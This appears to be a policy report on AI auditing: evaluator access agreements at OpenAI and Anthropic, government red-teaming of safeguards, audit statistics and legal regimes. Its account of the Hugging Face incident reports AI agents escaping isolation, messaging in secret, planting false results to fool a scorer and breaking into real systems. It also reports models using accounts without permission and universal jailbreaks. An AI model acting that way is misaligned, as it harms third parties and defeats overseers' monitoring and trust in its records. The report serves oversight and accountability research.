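Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will study OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and "reward hacking" (scoring well without doing the task as intended). Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of a model's internal calculations, and will use its software to monitor and debug training runs. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

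| Evaluator and company | People and time | Limits on access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No veto; Anthropic may require narrow redactions, which METR can challenge publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Unclear | Narrow investigation of one chapter | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may speak to and can withhold information on technical, security or intellectual property grounds | Two public reports; OpenAI may request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
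| METR at OpenAI | Unclear | One training run at first, within the access OpenAI agrees to | Unclear |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December; OpenAI approves the team | A handful of models, with selected tests and documents | Public report with redactions and no results on internal-only models; full report to a board committee |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Unclear | "Deep access", which neither company has defined | Mainly reports to OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings |

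An unusual rule in Apollo's terms limits what it can publish from conversations with OpenAI's staff. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's explanation that it can publish this information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

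Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team ignored a warning from the monitoring system. Apollo could publish this if the logs showed the warning and no response to it. The rule would do little harm here, and it might stop Apollo from publishing a mistaken memory as fact. But if she says a manager discouraged her, in conversation, from investigating, no log would show that, and Apollo could publish it only if OpenAI confirmed an accusation against itself. The rule therefore most restricts evidence about pressure on staff, which is one of the main reasons to interview them. Asking for confirmation might also reveal who spoke, since Apollo can talk freely only with people OpenAI has approved.

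Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that it cannot publish any results about such models. Those results will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The public will therefore learn less about internal models than about released ones, even though the internal models may be the most dangerous.

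### Comparing the agreements with the evaluators' open letter

The two companies' terms can be compared with the conditions in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September with more than 100 signatories. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, and Arvind Narayanan, who doubts many claims about catastrophic AI risk. Several signatories, including Transluce's chief executive, run organisations that would gain work if companies met the letter's conditions.

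The letter asks for evaluators who are independent of the company and control what they write. Transluce appears to meet both conditions, because it accepts nothing from OpenAI except computing and workspace and has editorial control apart from the restrictions above. Goodfire meets them less well. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks like contract work, and he cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's findings could still improve OpenAI's models, but a company that mainly advises its client's engineers gives the public little independent assurance.

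Under the letter's proposal, each company would also embed several organisations that cover a range of serious risks. OpenAI has chosen four, but they all study whether its models behave as intended and whether its safeguards would detect misbehaviour. Anthropic's evaluators cover a wider range because they include SecureBio, which examines chemical and biological weapons risks but has much less freedom than METR.

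The signatories accept redactions in what evaluators publish to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety, provided the process has a time limit. Transluce's agreement lets OpenAI request redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information", which could include almost anything Transluce learns inside the company. Apollo has some protection because OpenAI cannot request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, but a company that wants to hide one can usually find something confidential in it.

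The letter calls for direct communication between evaluators and the company's board. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, or raise concerns with the committee directly. The letter also calls for protecting evaluators from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding, if their findings embarrass the company. The main terms Transluce published include no such protection.

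Anthropic and OpenAI differ most in how much access they give evaluators. The signatories want evaluators to have the same access as the senior employees who carry out comparable risk assessments, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties. METR's access at Anthropic comes close to this but excludes model architecture and legally privileged material. Transluce says its access at OpenAI "is not comparable" to an employee's. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

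Apollo and Transluce can publish reports on their work with OpenAI without having their conclusions approved, but SecureBio needs approval at Anthropic, so OpenAI does better in this comparison. OpenAI has given four organisations partial access, while Anthropic has given one organisation much more access than the others.

### The dispute over "employee-like access"

On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators and said they would have "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, who says the November terms fall far short of this. According to her, only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal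 Slack messages.

If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Von Arx argues that interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots". Evaluators can request a document only if they have reason to think it exists, and an employee who mentions a failed test over lunch may give them that reason.

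METR's work at OpenAI is also narrower than METR wanted. In October, METR proposed that evaluators should ideally have similar access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same questions. Mother Jones points out that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its agreement would be "less expansive" than METR's proposal.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, described the access as deep and said it covered the tools and models most important for assessing the main safety claims. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

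OpenAI is right that the field has no settled standard, but the AI Evaluator Forum had published its conditions two months earlier, and Anthropic had given METR much broader access in October without an agreed standard. The lack of a standard is a good reason to begin with a pilot and change the terms later, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI's evaluators should start with so much less than Altman promised.

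Security concerns explain more of the difference. AI companies fear that evaluators could take their secrets to a rival, according to The Straits Times, and METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with voluntarily choosing capable evaluators, but thinks it has retreated from Altman's promise. He notes that OpenAI's announcement mentions its commitments under the White House Accord but not the September pledge. The accord may well allow these terms, since it doesn't require employee-like access.

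### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang around the beginning of October, while it was still negotiating with evaluators. All three worked on safety or alignment. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

OpenAI first said that an internal investigation had found that three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures (The Standard, *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*). The Wall Street Journal reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. In a longer statement on 9 October, OpenAI said the investigation had uncovered a serious breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described,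 and denied ever dismissing anyone, including them, for raising safety concerns (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*).

The researchers gave a different account. Korbak said the company told him, only verbally and without details, that he was fired for the way he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*. He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. In a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees, the three said Balesni had removed sensitive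 details from material before sharing it, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers shared, who received it or what the further breach was. Keeping employee matters confidential could protect the employees as well as the company, but it also prevents anyone from testing the accusation. Korbak's explanation of OpenAI's motive is his own inference. He was well placed to know what the company had asked him to do, but not necessarily what its investigators had found.

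Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. Six weeks later, OpenAI announced four evaluators, including METR, though the company agreed to a smaller assessment than METR had proposed.

The dismissals may still make OpenAI's employees less open with evaluators. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, expects them to discourage speech whatever the truth is. An engineer who doesn't know what Korbak did wrong can't know which answers to METR are safe. Clear written permission would help, and OpenAI's approved list could provide some of it by showing which employees may speak to Apollo. But the list protects those employees only if it also makes clear what they may say. The open letter's condition on retaliation covers evaluators but not the employees who talk to them, which is a serious gap because interviews depend on both.

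### What Google, Meta and xAI have done

Google and Meta took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, but xAI did not. The participating companies gave METR access only for a limited period. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter welcomes company leaders' calls for embedded evaluation and links to posts by Elon Musk, who runs xAI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

All three companies also signed the White House Accord. According to Anthropic, signatories pledged to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators". A company could keep that pledge by hiring a firm to read selected documents at its own office. It is unclear whether Google, Meta or xAI has let an evaluator work inside the company on terms like METR's at Anthropic.

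### Trade secrets and the first published results

The same information can be both a trade secret and evidence about risk. Suppose a developer finds a way to reward a model during training that makes it much better at long research projects but also teaches it to hide its mistakes. An evaluator would need the training records to explain the danger, but a rival could use them to copy the method, and the rival's model might also learn to hide its mistakes. NDTV reports that this overlap has been one of the main obstacles in negotiations between companies and evaluators.

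METR's November assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research is the first published result from access this deep. METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the assessment was separate from the company's commitment to embedded evaluators, although the two overlapped in time.

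With this access, METR estimated the speed-up at 1.9 times, compared with 1.7 times in Anthropic's published documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR attributed the increase to including newer, unreleased models. An evaluator working under Transluce's terms at OpenAI could not have published a result that depended on such models.

McCandlish defended Anthropic's redaction of most of METR's best evidence in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make it harder for others to check METR's work, but said that helping other developers go faster would worsen the risks METR is worried about. His argument is reasonable, but Anthropic also benefits commercially from withholding the information, and the public cannot tell which motive led to a particular redaction.

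METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Readers of the November report therefore know that much of the best evidence is missing, whereas readers of the summer pilot at OpenAI could not tell whether anything was. The right also gives the company a reason to redact less, because each removal may attract criticism. Transluce will go further by publishing what access it requested and which requests OpenAI refused, which will make refusals embarrassing for OpenAI.

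But knowing that evidence is missing doesn't let anyone check it. METR found no sign of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It said that its understanding had changed several times during the assessment and that it was not confident in this conclusion. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the conclusion. An outside specialist who knew of an obstacle METR had overlooked would therefore have no way to find the mistake. Readers who know about the redaction have reason to be less confident in the conclusion, but they can't tell whether the danger is greater or smaller than METR thinks.

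An evaluator also can't disclose limits it doesn't know about. Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm an engineer's statement, but not what an unapproved engineer would have told it. Even known limits can be hard to describe. METR said it could not clearly explain some of Anthropic's redactions without revealing the information it had agreed to keep secret.

Sending the full evidence to another independent reader would do more to address the problem than a longer list of limitations. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's unredacted findings and could press the company to act on them, although the public may never learn whether it did. A second evaluator with the same access as METR could check METR's reasoning. This would be especially useful for the Anthropic assessment, because METR says much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations,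 and researchers at both METR and Anthropic remain unsure how to read it.

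## What audits have found and what they miss

Outside testers have found serious faults in frontier AI systems, and developers have fixed many of them. Some of the best-documented cases come from two government bodies, America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which test models under voluntary agreements with developers.

### Faults that government testers found

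In May 2025, UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those for GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes unusually deep access, including prototypes of the safeguards, models without some of their usual restrictions, and the reasoning of the AI monitors that look for misuse. The testers searched for universal jailbreaks, attacks that get a model to answer many kinds of forbidden request.

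UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the testers attacked them again, and this continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. UK AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Its testers could still find universal jailbreaks, but this took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. OpenAI had turned off account bans for the tests, so a real attacker would probably have lost access before finding a jailbreak.

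CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent but attacked it after its release. CAISI found two flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker. When it combined them with a way to hijack the agent, the attack worked about half the time. The attack could have let someone control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

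Anthropic gave US CAISI and UK AISI early versions of the filters it uses to detect jailbreaks, along with unprotected models and design documents. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the institutes found weaknesses both before and after release. One universal jailbreak exposed such a general weakness that Anthropic redesigned the safeguards instead of just blocking that attack.

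These accounts come from the companies, which chose what to publish. NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, also credits the work with security improvements, but it refers readers to the companies' posts for details. The findings are still convincing because a working attack proves that a fault exists.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face breach

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face began as a test of hacking ability. OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents problems from ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, and turned off some of the safeguards it uses in its products. Most of the agents involved in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart and offline, but they found a way to exchange messages, reached the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems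 between 11 and 13 July.

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they received about 1,300 records of agents' work, with the agents' full reasoning, and a copy of the main message board. They spoke in depth with nine OpenAI researchers but could not run the research model. OpenAI initially planned a two-day on-site visit, then invited them back twice. They substantially revised their report after each return visit, which suggests that a two-day investigation would have been misleading.

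About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they wrongly believed it would reject answers they had obtained by cheating. Media accounts had described the break-in as an attempt to steal the benchmark's answers, but the agents had worked out how to generate those within hours of meeting on the message board. Better protection for the answers would therefore not have removed the agents' motive.

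The investigation also showed that an auditor can't always trust an AI system's records. About 7% of the agents' records contained false results that agents had inserted while testing ways to fool the scorer. The false results that the investigators noticed were small and obvious, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, although it was one of the two models in the attack. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

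OpenAI's response to the incident was outside the investigation's scope, so the main account of it is OpenAI's own technical report. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using shared software as a message board. On-call staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the test. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the software. They took it offline and repaired it, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until 20 July. OpenAI admits that it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

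OpenAI says it has since tightened the isolation of its research systems and expanded its monitoring of agents' reasoning. It now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. METR and Redwood did not check that claim. OpenAI expanded the monitoring after it knew what the agents had done, so even if the claim is true, an incident the system's designers had not seen would be a better test.

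It is hard to tell how many of these changes resulted from the outside investigation, because OpenAI was running its own at the same time. METR and Redwood's clearest contribution was a better public explanation of why the agents acted as they did. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's report left out the exact instructions it gave the agents. The outside report at least describes the instructions in general terms: agents were to use only the intended method and would fail if they used another.

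METR has called on AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers doing or reviewing the work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### Why a clean test can't rule out rare failures

METR and Redwood knew before they began that something had gone wrong. An auditor testing a new model doesn't know whether it has a fault, and a rare fault may not appear during the test.

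An auditor who runs 3,000 trials and sees no failures can report, with 95% confidence, that the model's failure rate is no higher than about 0.1%. If the model failed once in every 1,000 uses, the chance of 3,000 clean trials would be about 5%, and a higher failure rate would make that result even less likely. But if people use the model a million times a day, a rate of 0.1% means 1,000 failures every day.

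With no failures, the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials:

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day at that limit, with a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true rate could be much lower than the limit, or even zero, but the test can't show that. A limit of 1,000 failures a day might be acceptable if each failure is a badly formatted spreadsheet, but not if each is a break-in at another company. More trials reduce the limit, but at $10 each, 3,000 trials cost $30,000 and three million cost $30 million. Long tasks for AI agents can cost far more than that per trial.

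The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. An auditor who writes 100 tasks and rewords each one 30 times has 3,000 trials, but the model may respond the same way to every version of a task. In that case the auditor has only 100 independent results, and the upper limit is about 3%. The assumption also failed in the Hugging Face incident, where agents that OpenAI had launched as separate trials helped one another cheat.

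The trials must also resemble real use. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board when they had harder tasks and more time to reason. A test with easy tasks and short time limits would probably have underestimated the danger. Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested.

Deliberate attacks need a separate assessment. A jailbreak might appear in only one in a billion ordinary requests, because almost nobody would phrase a request that way by accident, but an attacker who discovers it can use it every time. Expert testers who search for such attacks, as UK AISI did, will learn more about this danger than an auditor who runs thousands of ordinary requests.

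### How scoring changes the result

Auditors must also decide which tasks to include and what counts as a success. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of them. Suppose a model solves 350 tasks in the intended way. It scores 39% if the auditor counts every task, but 50% if the auditor excludes the 198 that may be impossible. It could score 100% if it also discovered the agents' method of generating answers and the scorer accepted any correct answer.

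The 50% figure is probably the best measure of the model's skill at the intended tasks. The 100% figure would be a poor measure of that skill but a serious warning about cheating. An auditor who published only one figure, without explaining the scoring, could make the model look mediocre or extraordinarily capable, depending on which one they chose.

It is unclear how many of the tasks are impossible. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into by the intended method, but only 198 tasks, or 22% of the total, remain unsolved. One possible explanation is that models reached some correct answers by unintended methods, which would mean that some earlier scores were too high.

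Evaluators can reduce this problem by examining everything an agent did instead of only its final answer, as *Emerging Trends in AI Agent Evaluation* (2026) recommends. A Princeton-led group wrote the paper with researchers from Stanford, UK AISI and the Brookings Institution. In a summary of the paper, Chen, Rabanser and colleagues explain that agents now produce so much material that evaluators struggle to inspect it, and that the automated tools they use make mistakes and need evaluation themselves. Evaluators also find it hard to tell whether a change in an agent's performance came from the model or the software around it.

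Good laboratory results may not carry over to ordinary work. Chen and colleagues cite a METR trial in which software developers took longer to finish tasks when they used AI tools, although people had expected the tools to save time. The tools dated from early 2025, so the trial is weak evidence about today's agents, but it shows why evaluators need to study how people use a system as well as what it can do alone.

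The group advises having several evaluators examine the same question with different methods. If they agree, readers can have more confidence in the result, and if they don't, comparing their work may show that they defined the question differently. This is sensible while the field lacks settled methods, but it multiplies the cost. Some agents already cost tens of thousands of dollars to evaluate on a single benchmark.

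### When a finding expires

An audit finding may no longer hold once the model, its tools or its use changes.

Further training can change a model's behaviour. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model, it found that agents had probed systems outside their task more often as training went on. Some had received rewards for doing so. An auditor who tested an early version might have found little wrong, but that result would have been out of date by the end of the run.

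The software around a model can matter just as much. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the software and instructions from Codex, its coding product. With these, the tendency to break into systems outside the task could fall to less than 1% of its level under OpenAI's simpler research set-up. An auditor who tested only the product could correctly report that such behaviour was rare, but the finding would not apply to the research environment where the breach began.

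A change of use can invalidate a finding even if the system stays the same. If a hospital used a letter-drafting assistant to suggest drug doses, an error rate that was tolerable in letters could be dangerous, and an auditor who had tested the assistant only on letters would have no evidence of how often it gets doses wrong.

The continuous automated checks that Brundage and colleagues propose can detect a change soon after it happens and find faults too rare for a test to find. If a system is used a million times a day and fails 0.1% of the time, a monitor that catches only one failure in ten would still flag about 100 on the first day. An auditor who ran 300 trials would probably see none.

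Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks testing environments "cannot be trusted alone" and wants auditors to also sample what models do in real use. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen", according to Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* This objection is strongest for catastrophic failures, because even one would be too many. For frequent, less serious failures, sampling may be the cheapest way to find them.

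Someone also has to act on what a monitor detects. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert two weeks before the Hugging Face breach, and the staff who investigated it let the test continue.

### Tests that reached real systems

Testing has also caused harm. The Hugging Face breach came from OpenAI's own test, and outside evaluators had similar problems that summer. Irregular, a cybersecurity contractor, was testing OpenAI models on a simulated network. It had told the models they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake gave them access. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that a model had broken into a real website because the fictional target happened to share its name. Irregular paused the tests and said that related incidents in the same environment had involved other developers' models.

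On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reports that a third party's test environment had been left connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic has said it plans to work with METR on an independent review.

UK AISI, by contrast, had deliberately turned on internet access for a test that began on 25 July, so that agents could find and download tools as a human attacker would. The instructions listed the simulated networks the agents could attack but did not explain how they could use the open internet. UK AISI found 19 events in which models went beyond the test's scope. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which used outside accounts and services without permission, and the others involved another developer's models. UK AISI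 noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days into the test, and contained the activity within about an hour.

Evaluators can't remove this risk without making some tests less informative. They turn off safeguards to find out what a model can do, and they provide internet access because real attackers have it. Stronger isolation would prevent many accidents but could hide abilities that appear only when a model can search online and download tools. A reasonable compromise would be to fully isolate the most dangerous tests and limit the others to approved sites, with staff ready to stop a test at any time. OpenAI has promised to review how it settles these matters with outside testers.

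More testing also creates more chances for an accident. If each high-risk test had a 1% chance of reaching a real system, 40 tests a year would carry about a 33% chance of at least one such incident. This risk is a reason to require evaluators to meet security standards before they test dangerous abilities. It is a weak objection to compliance audits like those in Illinois, because an auditor can check records and interview staff without releasing an agent onto a network.

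### What an audit can establish now

An auditor can establish whether a company followed its procedures. To check OpenAI's new 30-minute rule, for example, an auditor could compare the times of serious alerts with the times when staff paused the activity, or stage an alert without warning and see what staff did. If an auditor had reviewed the incident records for the 27 June alert, the decision to let the test continue would have been an obvious one to question.

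Auditors can also test specific claims about a system. Suppose a developer claims that its monitoring detects at least 90% of agents' attempts to leave a test environment. An auditor could stage 200 varied attempts and count how many the monitoring caught. If it caught 190, that would be good evidence for the claim, as long as real attempts resembled the staged ones and the developer had not changed the monitoring since.

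No auditor can yet establish that a frontier AI system is safe. That conclusion would have to cover attacks nobody has invented and uses nobody has tried, and people would first have to agree on how much risk is acceptable. Even an audit at the highest AI Assurance Level, which is not yet feasible, could miss faults that the company itself had not discovered, though it would rule out significant deception by the company. An auditor can honestly report only which dangers they looked for, under what conditions, and how often a failure could still occur without their having seen it.

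## Whether audit duties change what developers do

An audit duty changes a developer's conduct only if someone acts on what the auditor finds. Developers sometimes do so without legal pressure. For example, CAISI found flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. But that repair took little effort and improved the product. A developer has much more to lose by acting on a finding that would delay a launch by three months, and may ignore it if there are no consequences for doing so.

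### From a finding to a consequence

Suppose an Illinois auditor finds in 2028 that a developer released a model before finishing the tests its own framework required. The company's directors could respond fastest, by delaying the next release or replacing the manager responsible, but the Illinois Act doesn't require the company to show them the audit report. It does require large developers to share employees' anonymous safety complaints with officers and directors every quarter, so an engineer's complaint is more certain to reach the board than the auditor's finding.

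The developer must publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, which gives customers a chance to react. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* predicts that the Illinois Act will change contracts with AI suppliers and the checks that businesses make before they buy. A bank might refuse to renew its contract until the developer fixed a fault found in the audit, and an insurer might raise its premium or exclude losses caused by the model. But neither would have much reason to act if the audit found that the developer had missed a test for biological weapons risk.

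The attorney general also receives the redacted report and could seek a penalty for the breach of the framework. The auditor can recommend improvements, but the Act doesn't require the developer to respond to them. People harmed by the model could use the report as evidence in an ordinary negligence claim, much as SB 813 allows in California.

Even a terrible audit result would not stop a developer from training or releasing its next model, provided its disclosure statement was current. The Act bars large developers from developing or operating frontier models in Illinois without this statement, which lists details such as owners and contacts.

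| Law or proposal | Could a finding stop training? | Could a finding stop release? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois Act | No | No |
| EU AI Act | No express power | Yes, if the Commission's own evaluation raises serious concerns |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Yes, if a verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk and the Secretary of Commerce orders a suspension | Yes, on the same condition |
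| California's November 2026 proposals | Unclear | Officials could order an immediate shutdown of a dangerous system |

### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 is an example of an audit duty with weak consequences. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion have had to hire an independent auditor every year to check the tools for race and gender bias. They must publish the results and tell applicants about the tool.

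The auditor compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.75. Under a rule of thumb in federal discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for the required documents in autumn 2023 as if they were applying for jobs. The students checked 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. After verifying the results and emailing employers to ask what they had missed, the researchers counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit report.

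These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law, because it covers a tool only if it replaces or substantially assists human judgment, and each employer decides whether its own tool qualifies. Two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Outsiders could not check this, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

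The published results were also suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market fall below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. The employers' lawyers may have had a good reason to advise this, since a poor ratio could become evidence in a discrimination lawsuit, while a single violation that continued every day for a year would cost at most $547,500 in city penalties.

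The number of published audits remained low. Gerchick et al. (2025) found 44 reports, covering 116 audits, by early November 2024. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results that December. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's consumer and worker protection department had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. The city relied on complaints to find violations, but its hotline operators misrouted 75% of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made. The department also had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's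 technology office. It agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviewing employers and having them demonstrate their tools where appropriate.

Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that the law led some employers to stop using the tools, even though nobody was enforcing it. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used the tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. It is unclear whether this reduced discrimination, because the human recruiters who replaced the software don't have to publish impact ratios.

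Some of these problems would be smaller in Illinois. Computing power and revenue determine which developers need an audit, so a developer has much less room to argue that it is exempt. The state will publish a list of the large developers that have registered, so a missing report will be easy to notice. The attorney general would have only a handful of companies to check and wouldn't have to wait for complaints. Auditors will also have a right to all the materials they reasonably need, whereas auditors of hiring software often can't see the data and inner workings of a tool the employer leases.

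Illinois does share New York City's lack of a minimum standard, because developers will write the frameworks that auditors hold them to. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that New York City's rules also leave auditors to settle many details of how they access a tool, what evidence they collect and how they interpret it. Illinois specifies few methods too, so one auditor might sample hundreds of release decisions while another reads the policy and interviews two managers. A developer that fears lawsuits can't withhold its report as easily as a New York employer can, but it can look for an auditor who writes milder reports.

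### Audits of large platforms in the European Union

Audits under Article 37 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) are a closer match, because they apply to a small number of very large technology companies. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether they meet duties such as assessing risks to the public, handling complaints and keeping a searchable archive of advertisements.

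For each duty, the auditor's conclusion is positive, positive with comments, or negative, and one negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. A platform that fails one duty gets the same overall opinion as one that fails twenty, so readers have to look at the individual conclusions. If the opinion isn't fully positive, the auditor recommends changes. The platform then has a month to adopt a report on how it will make them, or to justify not doing so and propose alternatives, and Illinois has no equivalent rule.

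The first audit reports came out in November 2024. Auditors reached negative conclusions on some duties at several of the largest platforms. The companies published responses that show what they promised to change, but not whether users were safer afterwards.

The European Commission began its most important investigations before it had any of these audit reports. It opened a case against X in December 2023 and announced preliminary findings in July 2024, four months before the first audits appeared. That case led to the first fine under the DSA in December 2025, when the Commission fined X €120 million over misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and barriers to researchers' access to data.

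TikTok responded much faster to a direct threat. In April 2024, the Commission said it intended to suspend a programme that gave users of the TikTok Lite app rewards for watching videos. TikTok suspended the programme within two days and later made a binding commitment not to bring it back in the EU.

The DSA cases suggest that a regulator with strong powers matters more than the audit, although the audits may have led to improvements that outsiders can't see. But the Commission could investigate X partly because anyone can look at a verification badge or try to search an advertising archive. Nobody outside an AI developer can look at a model that only its staff use, so an AI regulator would depend more on auditors to discover problems, though it would still need the power to act on what they found.

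### Penalties compared with revenue

Illinois can fine a developer up to $3 million for a repeat violation, which is 0.6% of the revenue at which a company counts as a large developer. A company with $50 billion in annual sales takes in that much in about half an hour.

| Maximum penalty | Share of $500 million in revenue | Share of $50 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144: one violation every day for a year ($547,500) | 0.1% | 0.001% |
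| Illinois: first violation ($1 million) | 0.2% | 0.002% |
| Illinois: each later violation ($3 million) | 0.6% | 0.006% |
| EU AI Act: 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher | 3% or slightly more | 3% ($1.5 billion) |

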